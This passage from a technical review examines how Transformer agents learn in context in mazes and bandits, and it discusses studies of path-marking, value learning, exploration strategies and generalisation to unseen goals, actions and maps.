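Aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the output under study, such as the network's score for one action. In words, the method moves gradually from the baseline to the real input, averages how strongly the output responds to input i along the way, and multiplies this by the total change in that input. The scores of all inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′).

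The averaging avoids a problem with ordinary gradients. Suppose an output rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 0.5, and then stays at 1. When the input is 1, a small change has no effect, so the ordinary gradient is 0 and the input looks irrelevant. Integrated gradients give the input a score of 1 because the whole rise depended on it.

Masking is a more direct test. The researcher stops the query from attending to chosen records by setting their attention weights to zero, then checks whether the action changes. For example, if the agent is at (0, 0) and the goal is at (3, 0), the researcher can hide the records of (1, 0) and (2, 0) and see whether the agent still goes right. Blocking access to the summary in Recurrent Summary Memory used the same principle, but masking individual records can show which ones affect the action.

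### Marking the path in a tree

An angle is of little use in a tree maze, because two dead ends can be side by side and still be twelve moves apart. The only route between them goes back through the root. In these mazes, Fang and Rajan found that the network instead marks the stored records on the path to the reward and uses those marks to choose a move.

For example, suppose the path from the root to the reward goes left to A, left again to B, and then right. The records of those three moves are marked, but a record of going right from A to a side passage C is not. An agent at A can look up its records of A, find the marked one and go left. At C no move is marked, so the reward must be elsewhere and the agent should go back up. In a tree, following the mark if there is one and otherwise going up always gives a shortest path.

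When the agent first went left at A, nothing in that step showed that a reward lay ahead. The network adds the mark later, when it processes the whole record, and stores it in its representation of that step. Fang and Rajan describe this as caching, which means saving an intermediate result for later use.

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, reverse-engineered a similar computation in more detail. Their six-layer network received the connections of a 16-node tree in shuffled order, plus a root and a goal, and had to output the path between them. It succeeded on 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees. The first layer joined the two ends of each connection into one representation. The later layers then traced the path from the goal toward the root, one level per layer.

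Working backwards from the goal avoids guessing, because a node in a tree can have several children but only one parent. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) makes the same point about Transformers that write out their steps. To find the path from the root to the goal, they first find the path from the goal to the root and then reverse it.

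Five layers of climbing cover only five steps. For longer paths, Brinkmann and colleagues' network also traced other pieces of the tree at the same time, stored them at positions in the sequence that it no longer needed, and joined them at the end. When the researchers replaced the contents of these positions with those from another tree, performance did not change on paths of up to four steps, hardly changed at five, and fell on longer ones. The network therefore used the stored pieces for paths that were too long to climb directly.

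Fang and Rajan's network has three layers, but a path from the root to the bottom of its maze has six steps, so climbing one level per layer would not be enough. If each layer instead joined two pieces of path end to end, the pieces could grow from one step to two, four and then eight. Nearby states also have similar codes, which may help the network identify which states lie toward the reward.

### Testing the case against value learning

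Fang and Rajan found that the network's choices depend on the angle or the mark, not on values that rise toward the goal. From these results, they conclude that the network uses neither value learning nor step-by-step planning.

The network's size is separate evidence for this conclusion in the grid task. If each layer carried a reward's effect back one cell, as in the simplest temporal-difference constructions, three layers would give an agent no direction when it was more than four moves from the goal. About 22% of start and goal pairs in a 5×5 grid are that far apart, so such an agent could not come close to the best return. The temporal-difference network that Xie and colleagues use to illustrate their construction has 15 layers.

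Because nearby codes are similar, one update could also raise the values of more distant cells. Failing to decode values with a linear formula would not rule them out, since a network could contain everything it needs to compute them without representing them in a linearly decodable form. With a discount factor γ, the value of a state d moves from a goal that ends the episode is γᵈ⁻¹, which is not a linear function of the map coordinates.

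The training method probably matters as well. Fang and Rajan's network was trained on labels that named the best action, so estimating returns was useful only if it helped the network choose that action. Wang, Blaser and colleagues found temporal-difference learning in networks trained to output values. Both results can be right, because each network learned a computation suited to its training target. Fang and Rajan's result is therefore good evidence about models trained to predict optimal actions, but weaker evidence about models trained on learning histories or directly for reward.

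### Testing the case against planning

A model that planned step by step would start from the current state, look up where each action leads, and continue until it reached the goal. Its choice of action should then depend on the stored records of the states in between. Fang and Rajan did not find the dependence expected from this kind of search.

These tests could miss some of the ways the model uses stored states and rewards. The baseline for the integrated gradients removed only the actions from the records, so the scores measure how much the recorded actions matter. If a record affects the choice only by showing that a certain state exists or that a reward was there, its score can be zero. The masking blocked only the query from reading the chosen records, one layer at a time. The query could still read them in another layer, or get the same information from a different record that already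 contained it.

The tree mechanism would provide that second route. To mark the path, the network has to connect the reward to the step before it, that step to the one before, and so on. This is a form of planning, even though the network does it while processing the record instead of searching forward from the query. The experiments are therefore evidence against a search that begins when the agent has to act, but not against all planning. The evidence against planning is stronger in the grid, where the angle makes a search unnecessary.

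*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) shows, in another kind of agent, how researchers could test this more directly. It studies a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The agent learned from reward and had no separate model of the game. For each square, the researchers could decode from the network's activity whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, these predictions formed routes that grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and became more accurate when the agent had extra time before its first move.

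Bush and colleagues then edited the agent's plan in 200 levels that had a short and a long route to the boxes. The agent normally took the short route, so they altered the activity for a few squares to represent the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the agent took the long route and solved the level 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% when they added random changes of similar size. In levels where the choice was how to push a box, the rates were 80.6% and 4.1%.

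The Sokoban result is stronger evidence than decoding alone, because changing the content of the plan changed the agent's behaviour. The same test would suit the tree maze. If the network uses the mark, moving it to another branch should send the agent down the wrong passage. The Sokoban result also shows that a network trained without a world model can learn to plan when its task requires it. An open 5×5 grid requires much less planning, so the absence of a search there is weak evidence about harder environments.

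Fang and Rajan analysed the best of several training runs. Runs that start from different random weights can arrive at different solutions, so training can produce the two mechanisms but may not always do so.

### Maps in large language models

Large language models also form maps from their context, but they don't always use them. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), Lepori, Linzen and colleagues named each cell of a small grid with an unrelated word and wrote prompts that listed the words along a random walk. Four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters developed representations in which words from neighbouring cells were close together. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) reports that this reorganisation happens in the middle and late layers as the context grows, while the early layers stay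 the same.

The models could continue the walk with a valid next word, but they struggled when the walk was in the user's message and they had to begin a separate reply, even though the map was just as clear. In a harder test, the prompt also gave examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two cells below it. The models reached only about 40% accuracy on a 4×4 grid, and did worse in most other settings. When the prompt listed the coordinates of every word, some models exceeded 75% on the same grid, so the rule itself was not the main difficulty.

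GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which reason in text before answering, did better when the words were arranged in a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Newer models may do better, but the open models' results still show that a map can be decoded from a network even when it plays no part in the network's answer. Lepori and colleagues call such a representation inert. Fang and Rajan's network was more likely to use its map, because training rewarded it for choosing the right direction in rooms with new codes.

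Value learning may also play a larger part in language models than in small networks tested in mazes. Demircan and colleagues found features resembling temporal-difference errors in Llama 3 70B. They also tested whether the model just repeats its past actions. In their two-step task, that rule predicted the model's choices worse than chance, while Q-learning predicted them best. The maze results are therefore little evidence that no Transformer learns values in context.

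Another of their experiments makes the contrast between maps and value learning less sharp. Llama read a random walk through 15 connected states with no rewards. Its internal features resembled the successor representation, which records how often an agent starting in one state can expect to visit each other state, with later visits counting for less:

M(s, s′) = E[Σₜ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s′) | s₀ = s]

The successor representation is a table of expected future visits to each state, counted with the term 1(sₜ = s′), which is 1 when the agent is in s′ at step t and 0 otherwise. The table is a kind of map because nearby states have similar rows. Temporal-difference learning can build it by updating expected visits instead of expected rewards. In Llama, the feature closest to the successor representation had a correlation of 0.62 with it and 0.49 with a simple table of one-step transitions. Switching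 off the feature that best matched the temporal-difference learning signal lowered the accuracy of Llama's next-state predictions from 24.3% to 18.9%. A network could therefore use a temporal-difference method to build its map and another method to choose a route on it.

### Agents that navigate without sight

A recurrent network cannot keep every past step. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) studied what such a network retains in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*. They trained recurrent agents to cross simulated copies of real houses while sensing only their own movement. The agents received the target's position, so they did not have to find a hidden goal, but they had to discover the walls by bumping into them.

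In houses absent from training, the agents reached 95.1% of their targets. Without memory they almost always failed, and their performance improved with longer memory, up to about 1,000 steps. Another version, trained in a single house with fixed coordinates, memorised the shortest paths and always succeeded there, but failed completely in other houses. New codes in every test are meant to prevent such memorisation.

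To find out what an agent's memory contained, Wijmans and colleagues copied its final memory into a second network, which they had trained to use such memories, and sent that network over the same route. Path efficiency, which compares the shortest path with the one taken and counts failures as zero, rose from 62.9% for the first agent to 85.0% for the second. A second network with a blank memory reached about 72%, so the copied memory accounted for about 13 percentage points of the gain.

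The second network cut out the first agent's detours and crossed parts of rooms where that agent had never been. It did equally well on the way back from the target to the start. A separate decoder could also draw a rough floor plan from the memory. The overlap between the predicted and true free space was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% when the memory came from an untrained network that had followed the same path.

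The agent's memory was also selective, keeping information that helped it reach the target and losing much of the rest. Decoders recovered the agent's past positions less accurately when those positions were on detours. The researchers labelled 216 episodes by hand and found at least one detour in 62% of them, and the detours lasted 101 steps on average.

The transplant shows that the memory contains useful spatial information, but it shows less about how the first agent used that information, because the second network was itself trained to read the memory. The result may also depend on the agents being blind, since an agent that can see the walls has less need to remember them. Among agents with a depth camera, the trained network did better on one measure of the decoded floor plan and the untrained network did better on another.

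### Recall and computation together

These experiments suggest that recall and a learned algorithm can work together. Fang and Rajan's network depends on its record of the reward, as goal recall requires. But when the codes are new, the network must turn its experience into a map or a marked path before it can return to the reward. It stores both past steps and the results of computations on them.

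In Dark Room, the model is given its coordinates, so it doesn't have to work out a map of the room. It is therefore still plausible that the model solves the task by recalling where the goal is, even though a network can learn to do considerably more.

These results also limit the claim that such a network has learned a general reinforcement-learning algorithm. Q-learning uses the same update in a grid and in a tree, but Fang and Rajan found that the model used an angle in the grid and a marked path in the tree. This suggests that training produces procedures fitted to the shape of the environment. These procedures work with new codes and new goals, but one that learned to use an angle in open rooms would not find a way around a wall.

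## How the goal is found before any reward has been seen

An agent has to reach a goal once before it can return to it. Until then, every reward in its record is 0, so a lookup of rewarded cells finds nothing. Under goal recall, the agent searches during this stage, but the method of search is left unspecified.

Unrewarded steps can still help an agent find the goal by showing where it is not. Suppose an agent starts each episode at the centre of a 3×3 room and makes two moves. The goal is equally likely to be in any of the other eight cells. If the agent moves to neighbouring cells at random, it reaches a goal next to the centre in one episode out of four and a goal in a corner in one out of six, so it needs five episodes on average. If it remembers where it has been, it can visit two new cells in each episode, such as (1, 0) and (0, 0) in one and (0, 1) and (0, 2) in the next. It then needs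 2.5 episodes on average and never more than four.

The same plan works in the 9×9 Dark Room. The 80 cells around the centre form four blocks of 20, and an episode of 20 steps is just long enough to visit every cell in one block. An agent that remembers which blocks it has searched finds the goal within four episodes. A random walk with a one-in-eight chance of finding the goal in each episode takes eight episodes on average.

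Some trained agents search in roughly this way. The agent in *ContraBAR* covers a grid methodically, uses its second episode to check cells it missed, and takes a shorter path after that. The agent of Zintgraf and colleagues also predicts the reward in each cell of a 5×5 grid. It predicts no reward in the cells it has visited and explores the others. But the researchers designed both methods to represent uncertainty about the task. An ordinary sequence model might instead copy the wandering of the agents in its training data, or learn a rule of avoiding whatever it has already tried.

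### A language model trained on random actions

Many reinforcement-learning methods make agents explore by adding random actions or a bonus reward for reaching unfamiliar states. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested whether an agent would learn to explore without such incentives. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, with deep Q-learning to estimate the value of each action from its recent history. The model had no search strategy to copy, because the training data came from uniformly random actions and Q-learning does not train a model to imitate the actions in its data.

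One task was a bandit with three arms, each with its own fixed chance of giving a reward. The other was Frozen Lake, a small grid where the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. Reaching the goal in t steps gave a reward of 1/t, so shorter routes scored higher. Each task lasted for a random number of episodes, 30 on average in the main experiment, before a new one replaced it. In the table, a score of 0 matches random play and 1 matches an agent that already knows the task.

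| Window (tokens) | Average episodes per task | Bandit | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 30 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 256 | 30 | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| 128 | 30 | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| 64 | 30 | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| 32 | 30 | −0.052 | not tested |
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 1,024 | 3 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 0.043 | −0.050 |

Shortening the window hurt performance sooner on the maps, where episodes are longer. However, a short window also removes memory of earlier steps in the same episode. If each step takes at least three tokens (action, observation and reward), a 64-token window holds at most 21 steps, so the start of the current attempt may fall outside it.

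In the last row, the map changed after every episode, but the agent still had a window of 1,024 tokens and could remember its current attempt. It did no better than random play. Memory within an attempt therefore helped little by itself on these maps, and most of the score of 0.670 must depend on memory of earlier attempts.

The scores are weaker evidence about the search because Rentschler and Roberts measure exploration mainly by total reward, and an agent that searches well but forgets what it found also gets little reward. Fewer repetitions also leave less time to use a discovery. Thompson sampling explores by a fixed, untrained rule, yet its bandit score fell from 0.614 to 0.092 when the average number of episodes dropped from 30 to 3. The trained model scored 0.325 in those short tasks, perhaps because training had fitted its exploration to the time available.

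For one map, the researchers also plotted where the agent spent its time over ten trials. Holes accounted for about 9% of its steps in the first three episodes and 0.2% from the eighth episode on. Falling into a hole earns nothing, so the drop suggests that the agent learned from unrewarded experience. But its exploration looks much less orderly than a cell-by-cell search. Even in the later episodes, it spent 73% of its steps in the starting cell and the cell below it. In some trials it kept walking into walls, and these long failures add more steps to the total than short successes do. In others it found the goal early by chance and stopped exploring.

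The researchers also filled the agent's context with random episodes before each test. If those episodes came from the same map, some may already have contained the goal.

### When future episodes carry no weight

In the main experiment, training also counted rewards from later episodes, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per episode. When Rentschler and Roberts lowered this factor to 0, the bandit score hardly changed, and the Frozen Lake score fell only to 0.408. They had expected exploration to disappear, since the agent would no longer gain from information that only helped in later episodes.

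They suggest that the model was doing something close to Thompson sampling. Its value estimates may vary erratically with the details of a long context, as if drawn at random from the plausible values. As evidence, they compared trials with the same payouts but different random records. The choices varied widely between trials at first and became more alike as the agent gained experience. However, an agent that always picks the arm with the highest average would show the same pattern, because short random records favour different arms by chance.

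A simpler explanation is that accurate estimates of immediate reward already produce some exploration. Suppose each arm's chance of giving a reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The expected chance is 1/2 before the first pull and 1/3 after one failure, so even an agent that maximizes only the next reward will switch to an untried arm. Likewise, an agent that has not found the goal must go somewhere new to earn anything in the current episode. Future episodes matter more once it has found a long route to the goal and could spend time looking for a shorter one. This would explain why removing the weight on future episodes hurt performance more on the maps, although Rentschler and Roberts did not test this explanation.

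*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) varied the same weight for language agents that had three attempts at each task. A weight of about 0.6 worked best in Sokoban and a simulated online shop. In Minesweeper, where the player must uncover hidden cells without hitting a mine, 0.9 worked better.

With a weight of 0.6, their agent solved 44.1% of Minesweeper boards on its first attempt and 74.4% within three. The best agent trained on single attempts solved 52.0% on its first attempt and 55.1% within three. We would expect a weaker start and a stronger finish if the first attempt serves partly to gather information. But their agent had also learned in training to write and use reflections on its failures, so exploration may account for only part of the gain. The untrained model produced the most varied attempts but solved far fewer boards, so variety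 alone is not useful exploration.

### Demonstrations with no learner behind them

Models trained by imitation can learn a search strategy from their data. In Algorithm Distillation, the data come from agents that had to find each goal themselves. Zisman and colleagues instead use a noisy demonstrator that is given the goal from the start, and the only thing that changes over time is its probability ε of taking a random action, which falls.

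In Dark Room and Key-to-Door, a model trained on this data performed about as well as one trained on real learning histories. A model can therefore improve in context without distilling an algorithm, although models trained on real learning histories may still have distilled one.

The model probably did not learn to improve by continuing the fall in noise, though a defender of the distillation view could argue that this fall is itself a simple improvement procedure. In the Key-to-Door experiment on the speed of improvement, the best schedule lowered ε by 7 × 10⁻⁶ per action. The model's context held 160 steps, so within one context ε fell by only about 0.001 (0.1 percentage points), which a model could hardly detect.

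When the noise fell ten times as fast, the improvement was easier to see, but the model did worse. Zisman and colleagues suspect that the fast schedule left too little exploration in the data. The model also did worse with slower schedules, which they attribute to the improvement becoming harder to detect. But the improvement was already nearly invisible at the best speed, so the mixture of successful and failed episodes may matter more.

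A model trained on this data can learn to wander until it finds a reward. A precise demonstrator usually reaches the goal within an episode, so a long record without rewards probably comes from a noisy one. Given such a record, an accurate model will predict mostly random actions and therefore take them. It does not learn to avoid cells it has visited, because neither the demonstrator's random moves nor its moves toward the goal depend on where the demonstrator has been.

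Random wandering may be enough to explain the published results. Zisman and colleagues tested their models for 250 episodes in Dark Room. Even if a random walk reached the goal in only one episode out of fifty, it would find it within 250 episodes in more than 99% of runs, so a high final return is not evidence that a model searches efficiently.

The model also depends on what the demonstrations contain. In Key-to-Door, when the demonstrator's best performance was only 15% of the optimum, the model learned to fetch the key but not to find the door, because the demonstrator had rarely opened it.

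### Asking for an episode better than all the others

*In-context Exploration-Exploitation for Reinforcement Learning* compares this kind of copying with ICEE, a method that uses uncertainty about the task. ICEE's demonstrator also knows the goal, but the researchers choose a new noise level at random for every episode, so later episodes are not systematically better than earlier ones. They label an episode 1 if its return is higher than that of every earlier episode on the task, and 0 otherwise. During a test, they set the label to 1 for every new episode, and the model then chooses actions typical of an episode with a higher return than any in its record.

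In the 3×3 room, suppose two failed episodes have ruled out four cells. An episode can beat a return of 0 only by reaching one of the other four, so the actions typical of a better episode lead there. The model can avoid the old cells without a separate rule for avoiding them. Leaving out a further input for the return it aims for within the episode, the desired probability of an action a given the history H is

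p(a | better, H) ∝ P(better | a, H) · U(a)

where U gives every action the same weight. Since the demonstrator takes some actions more often than others, training weights each example by U(a)/π(a), where π(a) is the demonstrator's probability of taking that action.

The researchers trained Algorithm Distillation on the same episodes, either in random order or sorted from the noisiest to the most precise. The table shows average returns in Dark Room over 100 test games.

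| Model | Episode 10 | Episode 30 | Episode 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICEE | 8.15 | 12.37 | 13.61 |
| Algorithm Distillation, sorted episodes | 0.05 | 3.83 | 12.48 |
| Algorithm Distillation, random order | 3.74 | 4.51 | 4.03 |
| Demonstrator | 5.13 | 5.13 | 5.13 |

With episodes in random order, Algorithm Distillation stayed slightly below the demonstrator's average. With sorted episodes, it nearly caught up with ICEE by the end, but its return in episode 10 was below the roughly 0.25 an agent would average by ignoring rewards. A likely reason is that the noisiest demonstrators took steps that brought them no closer to the goal, and that the model learned to leave the goal after finding it. This is good evidence that the model copied the pace of improvement in its training data even when it could have earned more by using the reward immediately, so models with similar final returns can search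 very differently.

In another test, the demonstrator moved left two-thirds of the time, and all the test goals were on the right. The copying model failed, and ICEE clearly outperformed a version trained without the correction for the demonstrator's habits. Copying common actions therefore cannot explain how ICEE searched. But the correction and the label are part of ICEE's training method, so the result does not show that ordinary action prediction would lead to the same search.

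ICEE's choices also became more certain from episode to episode, which the researchers take as a sign that it explores while it is uncertain. This fits their account, but an agent that wandered at random and then remembered the goal would also become more certain. Their results do not include how often ICEE revisited empty cells, which would be better evidence.

### New ground or old paths

Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026) measured such repetition in *METTA*. Their agent, also called METTA, had ten episodes of up to 500 steps to find a hidden goal in a 7×7 maze and return to it. The goal was at least ten steps from the start, and the agent received a reward only on reaching it. METTA keeps a summary of each episode and attends to the earlier summaries. The network is not strictly frozen. Most of its weights stay fixed during a test, but gradient steps update a small network inside it as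 the agent moves, and this inner network resets after each episode.

Najar and colleagues measured how much an agent repeated its path across two consecutive episodes. They divided the number of maze cells visited in both episodes by the number visited in at least one, leaving out the starting cell. An overlap of 1 means the agent visited exactly the same cells in both. METTA's average overlap was 0.79, compared with 0.94 for ECET and 1.00 for TrMRL, two Transformer agents. METTA also visited 45% of the maze, compared with 25% for ECET and 33% for TrMRL. It needed 195 steps per episode, while ECET needed 427 and TrMRL 373.

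A low overlap is a good sign only before the agent has found the goal. Suppose an agent visits 20 cells before finding the goal in its first episode, then takes the same direct route through ten of those cells in each of the next nine episodes. The overlap is 0.5 for the first pair of episodes and 1 for the remaining eight pairs, so the average is 0.94. This nearly perfect agent would have the same overlap as ECET. Najar and colleagues averaged the overlap over all pairs of consecutive episodes, so it is not enough by itself to tell which agent searched best.

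TrMRL averaged 373 steps per episode, so it was often retracing long routes rather than taking a short path to a known goal. METTA covered more of the maze in fewer steps, which suggests that it used its failed attempts to look elsewhere. The plotted paths support this, since METTA covered more of the maze in its first episode as training progressed, and its later episodes became more direct.

The researchers also trained a version without the summaries of earlier episodes. Its success rate on unseen tasks stayed near zero for roughly the first 500,000 training steps, while versions with summaries began to improve much sooner. Unlike shortening the window, removing the summaries leaves memory within an episode intact, so this result is better evidence that agents benefit from remembering earlier attempts. The result still combines the benefit of avoiding old paths with the benefit of remembering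 the goal. Measuring the overlap only up to the first success would separate the two.

### Learning to avoid what has failed

*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a network can learn to avoid failed choices. An agent explores a tree in which the goal is at one of the dead ends. It sees only its current position and whether it has reached a dead end, and it gets a reward only at the goal. It learns to follow one branch to the end, back up, and try another.

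The network has two attention heads. One finds the actions the agent has already taken from its current position and lowers their scores. The other favours going up at a dead end and going down elsewhere. Suppose a junction has three branches that each start with a score of 3, while going up scores −9. In a simplified version of the researchers' construction, the first head spreads a penalty of 60 evenly over the branches already tried. After two failures, the tried branches score 3 − 30 = −27 and the untried one still scores 3, so the agent takes it. After three failures, every branch scores 3 − 20 = −17, so going up becomes the best choice.

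Yang and colleagues prove that training on trees one and two levels deep can produce this mechanism, which then works in deeper trees. In their experiments, the learned weights approached the predicted pattern. However, repeating an action ended the episode without a reward, so training strongly favored avoiding repetition. In Dark Room, revisiting an empty cell only wastes time, so ordinary training may not produce this behavior as reliably.

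Avoiding visited cells and following uncertainty often lead to the same search, because one unrewarded visit is enough to rule out a cell. The two differ when some locations are more likely than others to contain the goal. If the training goals were always in the right half of a room, an agent guided by uncertainty would search there first, while an agent that only avoided visited cells would not prefer that half. A network can also learn to do both. When Yang and colleagues made some branches more likely to contain the goal and gave less weight to later rewards, the network learned to try the likelier branches first while still avoiding repetition.

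The same kind of test could show how a frozen Dark Room model searches. Researchers could train it on goals spread evenly over the room, then give it a record of unrewarded visits to the left half. If it copies random wandering, it should go left and right equally often in the next episode. If it avoids visited cells or follows uncertainty about the goal's location, it should go right. A second model, trained only on goals in the left half, could separate those last two explanations. After visits to part of the left half, a model that follows uncertainty would go to the remaining cells there, while one that simply avoids visited cells would also go into the right half.

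## How different an unseen task can be from the training tasks

If a model trains on goals in every cell of a room except one, a goal in that cell is unseen. If it trains only on goals in the left half, every goal in the right half is unseen, and the model has to generalise much further. Test tasks can differ even more, with new actions, new walls or a whole new game. Researchers have measured the effect of the difference between training and test tasks most precisely outside reinforcement learning, in problems where each task is a vector of numbers.

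### Stored tasks and general methods in regression

In-context linear regression gives a model pairs of an input x and an output y = w·x + noise, and the model then predicts y for a new x. The hidden vector w is the task, and it changes with each sequence. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained Transformers on a limited set of these vectors and tested them on new ones.

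With few training vectors, the Transformer behaved like a Bayesian who believes that no other tasks exist. Such a Bayesian estimates w as

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ ∝ exp(−Σₖ (yₖ − wᵢ·xₖ)² / 2σ²)

where the wᵢ are the training vectors and σ² is the variance of the noise. Above a threshold number of training vectors, the Transformer behaved like ridge regression, which allows w to be any vector:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

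Here the rows of X are the inputs in the context, and y lists their outputs.

Suppose the inputs are single numbers, σ² is 0.25, and the only training tasks were w = 1 and w = 3. The new task is w = 2.5, and the context holds the pairs (1, 2.5) and (2, 5). The first method assigns almost all the probability to w = 3, which fits the pairs far better than w = 1, so it predicts about 12 for an input of 4. Ridge regression estimates w as 12.5/5.25, or about 2.38, and predicts about 9.5, close to the correct answer of 10. With more examples, ridge regression's prediction gets closer to 10, while the first method assigns even more probability to w = 3 and still predicts about 12.

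Ridge regression also needs more than a lookup. The query is a new input, so its output isn't in the context, and the model has to combine several input-output pairs to predict it.

### The number of tasks and their spread

The number of training tasks doesn't measure how similar they are. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied both the number of tasks and their similarity. Each task was a vector of length 1 in ten dimensions, so the possible tasks form the surface of a sphere. The training tasks came from a cap of this sphere, made up of all vectors within an angle φ of a fixed direction. The tasks are nearly alike when φ = 15° and cover the whole sphere when φ = 180°.

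Transformers trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse outside it. Above 120°, they did about equally well everywhere, including on tasks within 5° of the point opposite the centre of the cap. With a 120° cap, those tasks are at least 55° from the nearest training task. A Bayesian whose prior included only the training tasks could do no better than choose the nearest one, which gives an expected squared error of at least 2 − 2cos 55°, or about 0.85, compared with 1 for always answering 0. The Transformers' error was far below 0.85, so they had not simply picked the closest training task.

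A cap of 120° contains about 94% of the sphere's surface in ten dimensions. But the transition stayed near 120° in three dimensions, where the same cap contains only 75%. Models trained on a cap of 45°, which contains less than 1% of the surface in ten dimensions, already showed some ability outside it.

Goddard and colleagues trained 480 models to see how the spread and number of training tasks interact. They trained four models for each combination of 12 cap sizes and 10 task counts, which ranged from 4 to 2,048. Models trained on too few tasks failed even on new tasks from inside their cap. Models trained on many tasks from a narrow cap generalised within the cap but not beyond it. Only models trained on many tasks from a wide cap did well on the opposite side of the sphere, and the number of tasks needed depended on the cap's width.

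Specialising also helped when the context held few examples. Models trained on narrow caps then predicted tasks from their own cap better than ordinary least squares, the standard general method, because they had learned which tasks were likely and needed fewer examples. A Dark Room model can benefit in the same way from storing its room's layout in its weights.

All of these tasks are still linear functions. Goddard and colleagues cite work by Yadlowsky and colleagues, who tested Transformers on a different kind of function from the kind used in training. The models largely failed, even after training on a variety of tasks, so training on more tasks of one kind did not prepare them for another.

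Goddard and colleagues also cite Hill and colleagues, whose Transformers failed on linear tasks at right angles to all the training tasks. This is probably because, when every training task is at right angles to the test task, some part of the input never affects the output in training, and the model can learn to ignore it. A wide cap contains tasks that vary in every direction, which would explain why training on one led to success even on the opposite side of the sphere. Success seems to depend on whether training made the model use everything the new task requires, and the angle between tasks measures this only roughly.

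### New goals in a familiar room

By this standard, the usual Dark Room tests are mild. If Lee and colleagues chose their 20 held-out goals at random, a held-out goal away from the walls has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of having no training goal among its four neighbours. The held-out tasks in Key-to-Door likewise mostly recombine positions seen in training.

Recalling visited states and rewards is enough for this kind of novelty if the model can compare its coordinates with those of the rewarded cell. The test would be harder if the training goals were all on one side of the room and the test goals on the other, because the model might have learned the comparison only for the directions it needed in training. Fang and Rajan's mazes require more than recall because they use new state codes in every test, so the model has no coordinates to compare.

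### New sets of actions

In Algorithm Distillation, the last layer of the network has one output for each action. If the third output means "left" throughout training, the model can learn to predict actions without using its context to work out what that output does. The layer also has no outputs for additional actions. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces* (Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues, 2024) therefore removes this layer and calls the resulting model Headless-AD.

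At each training step, they gave every available action a new random vector, with the vectors at right angles to one another. Headless-AD first reads the list of vectors and then the history, in which the same vectors stand for the actions taken. It outputs a vector â of its own, and one way to choose an action is to sample with probabilities

P(aᵢ) = exp(â·eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(â·eⱼ)

where eᵢ is the vector for action aᵢ. Because the vectors keep changing, training cannot store the meaning of any of them in the weights. The model has to learn from the history what each action does.

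The researchers tested this in a version of Dark Room where each action is a series of three moves. In each move, the agent goes up, down, left or right, or stays put, so there are 5³ = 125 actions. They used 50 in training and held back the other 75, and they used different goals for training and testing. An episode ends with a reward of 1 as soon as the agent's path crosses the goal.

Ordinary Algorithm Distillation handled new goals but did worse when its 50 actions were reordered or replaced with 50 unseen ones. Headless-AD kept a high success rate with every set of actions, including all 125 at once. It also did better than versions of Algorithm Distillation retrained for the larger sets.

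Training Algorithm Distillation on shuffled actions did not help, although the Decision-Pretrained Transformer had learned to handle rearranged actions in its own Dark Room. One difference is the number of possible orders. The five actions in that Dark Room can be ordered in 120 ways, and training can cover a large share of them, while 50 actions can be ordered in about 3 × 10⁶⁴ ways.

Headless-AD needs to remember which cells it has visited, what rewards it received, and which action took it from one cell to another. It could still use this record in a simple way. If every episode starts in the same cell, an agent that has reached the goal once can repeat the same actions, and its success rate would be perfect even if the route was poor. Counting the actions in each later episode would show whether the agent combines what it knows into a shorter route.

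The unseen actions are also less varied than you would expect from their number. Away from the walls, three moves can end in only 25 positions relative to the start, so many of the 125 actions have the same net effect.

The bandit experiments are harder to explain by replay, since an arm that gave a reward once may not give one again. Sinii and colleagues trained Headless-AD on histories from Thompson sampling on bandits with 4 to 20 arms. Without further training, it did about as well as Thompson sampling on bandits with up to 50 arms. This is fairly good evidence that the model learned a procedure that doesn't depend on the number of arms, though that procedure could be a short rule based on each arm's average reward.

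### New maps

A new map can change both where the agent can go and where its goal is. *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver* (2025) describes an experiment in which Rentschler and Roberts fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model than the Llama 3.2 they used later, with deep Q-learning on Frozen Lake. With its weights frozen, the model improved over repeated episodes on maps absent from training, and it could combine parts of different episodes in its context.

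Remembering the goal's location and heading straight for it would often fail on such maps, because a hole may lie in the way. The agent also has to remember where it failed.

An agent may also need to combine parts of different episodes. Suppose that in one episode it takes ten moves to reach a cell B and four more to reach the goal. In another, it reaches B in three moves and then falls into a hole. The best route known from these two episodes takes seven moves, three to B and four from B to the goal, but the agent has never walked it from start to finish. Repeating the first episode would take 14 moves, and repeating the second would lead into the hole.

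An agent could find the seven-move route by learning values, which spread back from the goal through B to both paths. It could also find the route by marking the recorded moves that lead to the reward, as Fang and Rajan's network did in tree mazes. Finding such a route is therefore evidence that the model computes something beyond recall, but it does not show which computation the model performs.

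### New games with a demonstration

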